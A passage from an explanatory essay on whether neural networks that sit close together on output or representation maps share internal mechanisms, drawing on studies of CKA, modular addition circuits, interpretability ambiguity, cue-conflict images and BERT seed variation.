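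One set of maps, drawn with MDS, was based on the geometry of the networks' hidden states. The distance between two networks was one minus their average correlation from SVCCA, a version of CCA that first removes the directions with little variation. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. CKA gave similar results.

The other set compared the networks' fixed points, the states that barely change while the input stays constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, roughly at the corners of a cube. It also had unstable fixed points, from which the state moved towards one of the stable ones. The researchers started each network 100 times from near each fixed point, recorded where the state went, and compared the resulting tables of transition probabilities. On this map, networks of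 all architectures were much more alike.

Architecture made a difference in one map but not in the other. Both maps can be accurate, because a cube can be stretched or bent without changing which corners are stable or how the state moves between them. These transitions are closer to what most people mean by a mechanism, since they describe how the network stores and updates a memory.

The networks' dynamics did not agree completely. The tables could be compared only if they had the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the total. This would tend to make the rest look more alike. When the task was to add up a signal, the fixed-point map still grouped networks by activation function. The simplest architecture also stored the running total along one direction of the hidden state, while the others spread it over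 several.

Geometric similarity wasn't even a reliable sign that two networks had learned the same task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that trained ReLU networks were closer, on average, to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with another activation function, tanh. A map built from such distances may therefore reflect the networks' components more than what they learned.

### Whether models converge on a shared representation

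Qiao and colleagues found that the answers of newer language models are becoming more alike. Whether networks' internal representations are also converging is more hotly disputed. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of the world. They argued that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

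The measure of alignment was neighbour overlap, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. On a UMAP plot of the models, the strong ones lay close together and the weak ones were more scattered. The average alignment within groups of similar performance showed the same trend, so the result doesn't depend on the UMAP projection.

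Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. That is about 16 times the chance level, but it means that fewer than two of ten neighbours matched. They left open whether this alignment was strong or weak. They also acknowledged that two models can't converge fully if an image contains information that its caption lacks.

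#### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can appear more similar even when their representations are unrelated. CKA rises with the ratio of units to inputs. If two networks have 4,096 units each and all their activations are independent Gaussian samples, their CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.8. The effect is smaller if the activations vary mostly along a few directions, as those of real networks often do. The overlap of ten nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance level here is about 0.01 regardless of width.

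Model depth is a second source of bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that reporting only the maximum hides where in the models the alignment occurs.

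Gröger and colleagues corrected both biases by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer matched the other model's inputs, and recalculating the highest score. Repeating this many times gives a threshold, τ, that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time. If s is the observed score and its maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

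They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original design with 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The overall geometry may still be converging to some extent, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it was with the raw scores.

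#### Testing the neighbours with more images

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour result. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree simply because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

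The queries were still the original 1,024, but the search for their neighbours covered larger collections. The table gives the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Collection searched | Nearest neighbour only | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Some fall in the score is unsurprising in a larger collection, because the ten nearest neighbours are much more similar to the query, which makes the test stricter. But the fall isn't inevitable, since pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept a stable overlap in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. At 15 million pairs, however, this is 150,000 neighbours, which can only test agreement on broad categories.

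Koepke and colleagues also found that, for recent models, the link between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision levelled off. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced detailed alignment. They argue that the neighbourhoods in Gröger and colleagues' study are coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 cover about 1% of the collection. This is a good objection to the claim of shared local structure, because Gröger and colleagues didn't test larger collections, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the models agree on broad categories.

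The dispute is partly about what counts as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies reach different conclusions because they use different criteria of alignment, such as neighbours or distances. A map based on neighbour overlap in a small collection could show vision and language models moving closer together, while one of the same models based on corrected CKA might show little change.

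The training method may matter as well. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a theorem for a family of models that learn by predicting one representation from another. Under the theorem, separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if images and text describe the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. These conditions are demanding, since most captions leave out much of the picture. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did, so scale is evidently not the only influence.

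#### Agreement without the same reasoning

Even strong alignment would not show that models compute in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their representations were more similar than their reasoning. CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design rather than training, which fits the earlier result for recurrent networks.

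*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that measures such as CKA can't determine what a representation is about. If every cow in the probe set stands on grass, one network may group the photographs by animal and another by background, and the two representations can still match perfectly.

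## Networks with the same outputs and different internal mechanisms

If two networks are neighbours on a map, it is tempting to conclude that they work in the same way. An analyst who had spent months working out how one network operates could then assume the same of its neighbours. The inference has four steps:

1. The networks are close on the map, so their output vectors are close.
2. Their output vectors are close, so they compute nearly the same function.
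3. They compute nearly the same function, so they represent their inputs in similar ways.
4. They represent their inputs in similar ways, so they share a mechanism.

Measuring the distances between the original output vectors shows whether they are close, but networks that differ only on unusual inputs can still compute different functions. Even networks with identical outputs on every possible input can have different representations and mechanisms.

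### Changing the representation without changing the function

The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden layer and no activation function. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into the hidden activations h = W₁x, and a matrix W₂ turns these into the output W₂W₁x. Let M be any invertible matrix, which means that it has an inverse M⁻¹ that undoes it. Then

(W₂M)(M⁻¹W₁) = W₂(MM⁻¹)W₁ = W₂W₁

A network with weights M⁻¹W₁ and W₂M gives the same output as the original for every input, so no probe set can distinguish the two by their outputs. But its hidden activations are M⁻¹h instead of h.

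For example, a network might have two hidden units that copy its two inputs, and output their sum. If M⁻¹ adds three times the second hidden value to the first, the second layer can compensate by subtracting twice the second value from the new first value, instead of adding the two.

| Input | Output of both networks | Original hidden activations | Altered hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
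| Q = (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| R = (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

In the original hidden layer, P and Q are the closest pair (1.41 apart) and Q and R the most distant (3.16). In the altered layer, Q and R are the closest (1) and P and Q the most distant (2.24). The two networks would have the same position on a map of outputs but could be far apart on a map based on distances between hidden activations. All such distances stay the same only if M is a rotation or a reflection.

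In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the weights that let a two-layer linear network solve a given task. These weights can vary in more ways than M alone allows, because the hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it. For a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the hidden activations of the items formed the shape of an elephant.

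Some solutions have much less freedom. If a linear network with one hidden unit has to multiply its input by 6, the weights can be 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or √6 and √6. The sums of their squares are 37, 13 and 12. Requiring the smallest possible sum leaves only the last pair, or the same pair with both signs flipped. In larger linear networks, the same requirement means the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected, so the training data alone determine the distances between inputs in that layer.

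Small weights also protect a network against errors in its weights. An error in one layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so small random errors do about three times as much damage to the pair 1 and 6 as to the pair √6 and √6. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks most robust to such errors all have the same geometry, up to rotation and reflection. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data don't determine the geometry, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

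They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, but the probabilities could change, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the linear result. However, changes that keep a ReLU network's function exactly the same, such as rescaling or duplicating units, were enough to destroy the link between the task and the similarities among the hidden activations.

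This theory describes which networks exist, not which ones training finds. It also describes representations more than mechanisms. The two networks in the table both multiply by one matrix and then by another, so few people would say they use different mechanisms.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a clearer example. It compares a recurrent network of four noisy parity units, which respond to whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, with a feed-forward chain, in which signals never return to an earlier unit. When the experimenter reads the response, both systems have exactly the same output probabilities for every input. However, a measure of how strongly a system's parts are integrated is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recording only the outputs at that moment cannot distinguish the systems, however many trials are run, but recording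 a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The paper also proves that, for any chosen response time, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same output probabilities at that time.

### When outputs are close but not identical

Neighbours on a map rarely have identical outputs, so it matters how much a small distance guarantees about their internal similarity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that end in a softmax in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* In these models, the logit for label y on input x is f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the model's last hidden representation and g(y) is a vector of weights for the label. The labels can be image classes or the possible next tokens of a language model.

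If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and labels, a theorem guarantees that their last representations are the same up to an invertible linear change, like the M above. The theorem requires diversity, meaning that the representations and the label weights vary in every direction. That takes more labels than the representation has dimensions. GPT-2, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has enough labels, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer doesn't.

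Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only close. For any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose last representations are not related by any linear transformation.

KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose two models classify a picture of a truck. One gives "truck" a probability of 0.999, "ship" 0.0009 and "horse" 0.0001, and the other swaps the values for "ship" and "horse". The KL divergence between them is only 0.0018, although one model represents trucks as more like ships and the other as more like horses. If the probabilities of "ship" and "horse" fall tenfold in both models, the divergence falls to 0.00018, but each model still gives its second choice nine times the probability of its third.

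In the proof, the models arrange their classes in different orders, and the label weights grow longer while the representations stay fixed. Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair:

| Length of the label weights | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

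The mean canonical correlations here are close to 0, whereas a value of 1 would mean that the representations are the same up to a linear transformation. Longer label weight vectors mean greater confidence, so two confident networks can be neighbours on a map even though their representations are almost uncorrelated.

The third column is an alternative distance for which Nielsen and colleagues could prove a guarantee. Its main term is

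√Var[log p(y|x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y|x) / ψ′(y)]

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities and the variance runs over inputs. The scale ψ(y) is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the difference between the log-probabilities of y and a reference label. The distance takes the largest such value over the labels, along with a matching term that exchanges the roles of inputs and labels, and adds a small penalty for differences in scale. Because it uses logarithms, a swap between 0.0009 and 0.0001 counts as much as one between 0.9 and 0.1.

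If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two models' representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Dε, where D is the number of dimensions. The theorem assumes a slightly stronger form of diversity and requires some covariance matrices to be invertible. It also excludes models that give every input the same probabilities or always give two labels equal probability. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2D), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

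Real networks can be far outside this range. Nielsen and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last representation. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, they lay between cars and horses. The alternative distance between these two networks was about 1.55, so the bound gave no information. Their KL divergence was 1.13, almost as large as their test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, which measure each network's divergence from the correct labels. The pair therefore shows that networks with different representations can perform equally well, but not that they can have close outputs.

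The guarantee doesn't extend to the language-model maps based on log-likelihood vectors, although these also use the variance of log-probability differences. The vectors are computed only from the probabilities of tokens that occur in the texts, whereas the theorem requires the probabilities of nearly all the alternatives. The theorem also covers only the last representation. Nobody yet has a comparable result for the earlier layers, where most of the computation happens.

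### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image, which is also its output vector. The probe set contains every input the network will ever receive, so two networks that draw the same image give the same output for every input.

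One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images generated by networks. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights of the parents' networks and added units. Over many generations, one line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The trained network's image looked identical to the original.

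Each hidden unit also has a value for every pixel, so the researchers could display it as an image. In the evolved network, patterns with left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units showed irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

Changing a single weight also had different effects in the two networks. In the evolved network, it could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorted the image in some meaningless way, whichever weight was changed. Kumar and colleagues picked the clearest examples for both networks but published the full set.

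Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has the same tidy structure as the evolved one, but in a scrambled form. They viewed its activations along their principal components and changed all the weights together in random directions. Neither method made the trained network look orderly, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

This is strong evidence that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly in organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about how often neighbours on an ordinary map differ in this way. The main comparison concerns one image, with two others in support, and the two networks came from very different processes. People had repeatedly chosen images they found interesting in the evolved network's ancestry, and symmetry appeared there long before the skull did. Two networks trained by gradient descent on the same data have far more in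 common.

The two networks have different histories in function space. The evolved network's ancestors drew symmetric shapes and then faces, whereas the trained network moved directly towards the skull. A map of the final networks would show a single point, but a map that included their earlier versions would show two separate paths. These paths would be a reason to look inside the networks, but they would not establish that the mechanisms differ, because different paths could lead to the same mechanism.

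Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar hidden disorder. When they asked GPT-3 to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it was right three times out of three, but it was wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They suggest that it used different procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer makes this error. It may have a single procedure for counting or several that all now work, and, as with the skull, correct answers alone can't distinguish the two.

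### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a well-studied task for which networks can learn different mechanisms. Numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found that they learned two main procedures.

Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The number a has the position (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The "clock" then works as follows:

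1. It adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates, since cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b), with a similar formula for the sine.
2. It gives each possible answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer.

The "pizza" never adds the angles:

1. It averages the two positions. The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)), so it lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum.
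2. It determines which line the midpoint is on. The region around each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. The logit for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The pizza uses the midpoint between the two points, which is 0.26 from the centre in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. The sums 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 have different answers, but the numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the dial, so both midpoints are at the centre.

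With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A clock network with three circles was still 100% accurate.

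The clock procedure requires multiplication, which a transformer can do through attention, where some tokens determine how much weight others get. The pizza procedure requires only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Accordingly, the network with ordinary attention used the clock, and a similar network with fixed, uniform attention used the pizza. For single circles in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, they found a fairly sharp switch between the two procedures, though some networks seemed to combine them.

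The two procedures would look the same on a map based on predicted labels, because both are always right. A map based on logits could separate them, because the pizza's logit for the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are, and the clock's doesn't. On a single circle of a 12-hour dial, the pizza gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, while the clock gives 1 for both.

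#### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates (a coset), and only 10 is in both sets.

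A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way. But a hidden unit whose response to numbers follows a cosine wave is active for some numbers and inactive for others, so it picks out a rough set of candidates, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Units with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the output layer gives the highest score to the number that best fits them all. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed for one number to score clearly higher than the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and results from the networks they trained were consistent with this.

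They tested the idea on transformers and plain networks with one to four layers, using many seeds and both prime and composite moduli. In most cases they could replace the first layer's units with fitted cosine waves, and units in later layers with sums of such waves, without losing accuracy. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly, as expected if the networks approximate the theorem. A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), reports that transformers with uniform or ordinary attention mostly had disc-shaped representations in their first layer, so the contrast between the two kinds of network may be smaller than it first seemed.

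The evidence for a common pattern is good, but it doesn't show that distinguishing the clock from the pizza was a mistake. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two are very different circuits. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links that programmers can write with different data structures. A researcher can treat the clock and the pizza as the same when describing the general strategy networks find for modular addition, but not when predicting the effect of removing a circle, because the pizza then fails on nearly opposite numbers.

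### Distant networks that work alike

Distance on the map is also unreliable evidence that two networks have different mechanisms. A program that sorts a list in ascending order and one that sorts it in descending order can differ in only one comparison, but they return different results for almost every list. Similarly, two networks can share all of their hidden computation and differ only in their final weights, and their outputs may still have little in common. Changing only a network's confidence can also move it a long way on the map.

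Two networks trained on modular addition can both use the pizza algorithm but with circles that have different values of k. They are then least confident about different pairs of numbers, so they would be some distance apart on a map based on logits.

A real difference between two networks' outputs proves that their computations differ, but it doesn't show whether they differ in strategy, in a detail of the final layer or in a single number.

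### Does "same mechanism" have a fixed meaning?

The dispute over modular addition suggests that whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the level of description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that a single network can have many incompatible explanations even when the level of description and the standards of evidence are fixed.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". To find out which of these the network uses, the researchers tried the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers networks.

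One strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that performs the task by itself, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps.

The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units that behave like its intermediate steps. Each match is tested by giving a unit the value it would have for a different input and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A search with only two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

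As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

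Some of these explanations are surely close variants, such as circuits that differ by one unnecessary unit, so the totals exaggerate the disagreement. The networks are also tiny, and the standards may be too lax. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also say that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network.

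For a map of networks, the result means that the claim "these two share a mechanism" is neither true nor false until someone defines what counts as sharing one. Nearly all small XOR networks may share a mechanism if one common explanation is enough, but perhaps no two of them do if every valid explanation has to match. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) argues that the field lacks a rigorous measure of mechanistic similarity. It proposes one that compares only the networks' weights and ignores the order and scale of the units, but this works only for networks with certain activation functions. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) requires two circuits to at least do the same job to count as the same, and adds other points of comparison, such as when each circuit appears during training.

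Adding a map of representations can still miss differences in mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes MNIST networks that were statistically indistinguishable by CKA and a related measure but differed in what their individual units responded to and in how the units were connected. Incomplete recordings can also hide such differences. In the four-unit system from *Same behavior, different mechanism*, very different mechanisms produced identical data when just one unit was left unrecorded.

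### The case for output maps

The examples of networks with the same outputs and different mechanisms are mostly networks that someone constructed, evolved or deliberately altered. Networks on a typical map are trained in similar ways on similar data, and they may share mechanisms far more often than the theory requires.

There is some evidence that separately trained networks can develop similar internal mechanisms. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the recurrent networks they trained mostly had similar fixed points, whatever their architecture. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports relative success in matching one simple component, attention heads that attend to the previous token, across seeds and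 sizes of a single architecture. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths on an artificial task and found that wider networks had more similar representations.

There is a possible theoretical reason for this. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, and these are the ones with little freedom in their representations. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, also favour such solutions.

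However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circular arrangements, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain most of these arrangements.

The evidence suggests only that networks with similar training often share mechanisms, which an analyst could assume from the training records without a map. For the map to add anything, close neighbours would have to share mechanisms more often than distant networks with the same training do. None of these studies tested whether they do.

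Modular addition comes closest to supporting the idea that a map of outputs can reveal internal mechanisms. To classify their networks, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 for their network that used the "pizza" procedure and 0.85 for the one that used the "clock" procedure. They consider this the more decisive of their two tests for the pizza procedure, and it uses only outputs. A map based on the same logits would therefore contain the information needed to separate the two procedures, at least in clear cases. But Zhong and colleagues knew what the pattern meant only because they had already worked out both procedures by studying the networks' internals.

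A more modest use of maps is to choose which networks to reverse-engineer. This takes a lot of work even for a small network, so doing it for a thousand is impractical. An analyst could examine a few networks from each cluster and any that lie outside the clusters, including some close neighbours to test whether closeness predicts a shared mechanism in that collection. The networks from each cluster should be chosen at random, because those at the centre may not be typical.

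If three randomly chosen members of a large cluster all use the same mechanism, up to 63% of the cluster could still use another, at the 95% confidence level. The limit falls to 26% if ten randomly chosen members all use the same mechanism, and to just below 10% if 29 do.

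## Choosing test inputs that separate mechanisms

A map can separate networks with different mechanisms only if its probe set contains inputs on which those mechanisms give different answers. Ordinary test sets may contain very few such inputs.

### An example with shape and texture

Suppose three networks classify pictures as cats or elephants. S1 and S2 use the animal's outline, while T uses its skin texture. The two cues agree in ordinary photographs, but we can edit an image so that they conflict, for instance by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to "cat".

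| Image | S1 (shape) | S2 (shape) | T (texture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with cat fur | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Elephant with elephant skin | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cat outline, elephant skin | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Elephant outline, cat fur | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The Euclidean distances between the networks depend on which images the probe set includes:

| Probe set | S1 and S2 | S1 and T | S2 and T |
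|---|---|---|---|
| The two ordinary images | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| All four images | 0.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On ordinary images, S1's nearest neighbour is T, which uses a different cue. Adding the conflict images makes S2 its nearest neighbour.

A few conflict images in a large probe set may not be enough to separate the mechanisms. If the probe set has 10,000 ordinary images and 100 conflict images that follow the same pattern, S1 is 8.0 from T and 10.05 from S2, so T is still closer. It takes 159 conflict images to reverse the order. An analyst who wants to know which cue the networks use should therefore draw a separate map from the conflict images alone. The same applies when program code is a small share of the probe texts for language models.

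### Cue-conflict tests on real networks

The best-known test of this kind comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). People and image classifiers both recognised almost all the ordinary pictures of objects. When pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 17.2% for VGG-16.

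These percentages show that the networks respond differently to the conflict images, but later studies dispute that the percentages measure a general preference for texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the test images' textured backgrounds with white, then gradually restored them. ResNet-50's texture preference rose in proportion to the strength of the background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also objects that texture takes up more of each picture than shape does. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that, conversely, some of the supposed textures contain recognisable outlines.

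A map made from conflict images can show that two networks follow different rules, but identifying those rules requires images made in several ways. The same caution applies to the finding in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) that standard image networks mostly followed texture on a conflict set, while networks trained with language guidance relied more on shape.

### A hundred copies of BERT

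There is also evidence beyond artificial conflicts that similar networks can learn different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each copy was trained to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

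The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose simple shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. Under this assumption, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test examples | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
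| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On MNLI, two copies gave different labels to only 6.9% of the examples on average, compared with about 28% for two networks with the same accuracy and independent errors. A map based on MNLI would therefore place the copies close together. The HANS examples where the shortcut fails have only two possible labels, so the best and worst copies must disagree on at least half of them.

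However, unfamiliar inputs do not always separate networks. Nearly every copy failed on the passive sentences, so a map based on those alone would again place the copies close together. The best copies were also far from mastering grammar, since guessing would give 50% on HANS. But every copy scored at least 93% on examples where the shortcut works, so they were not simply guessing.

Some variation between runs comes from the particular examples in a test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over all inputs of the same kind. Most of the apparent difference in quality between runs therefore came from which examples were in the test set. This effect can't plausibly explain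 the HANS result, where the standard deviation was 12 points.

### Whether newer models vary as much

Recent models can show the same pattern as BERT, which dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six different seeds to train a speech-recognition system built on a language model. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. Across three seeds of a larger model, Granite-Speech-8B, the rates differed by up to 0.06 and 2.66 points respectively.

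Other tests show much less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) checked whether language models give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. It compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration. The accuracy gap between the best and worst seed, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.020 and was 0.160 or less in 90% of the combinations. Models with equal accuracy could still fail on different sentences.

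The words in the test inputs also affect how far apart models appear. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between language models that differed only in their seeds. During training, the models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. A probe set with many names and technical terms would therefore tend to place the same models further apart.

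### Straight lines between two networks' weights

Another way to look for differences is to average two networks' weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with McCoy and colleagues' BERT models. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models and L is the loss, the height of the barrier between them is the largest value of

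L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)

as α goes from 0 to 1. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is 0.2 high.

Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any section of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier between the two ends is zero, but the barrier between the second and fourth points is 0.2, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

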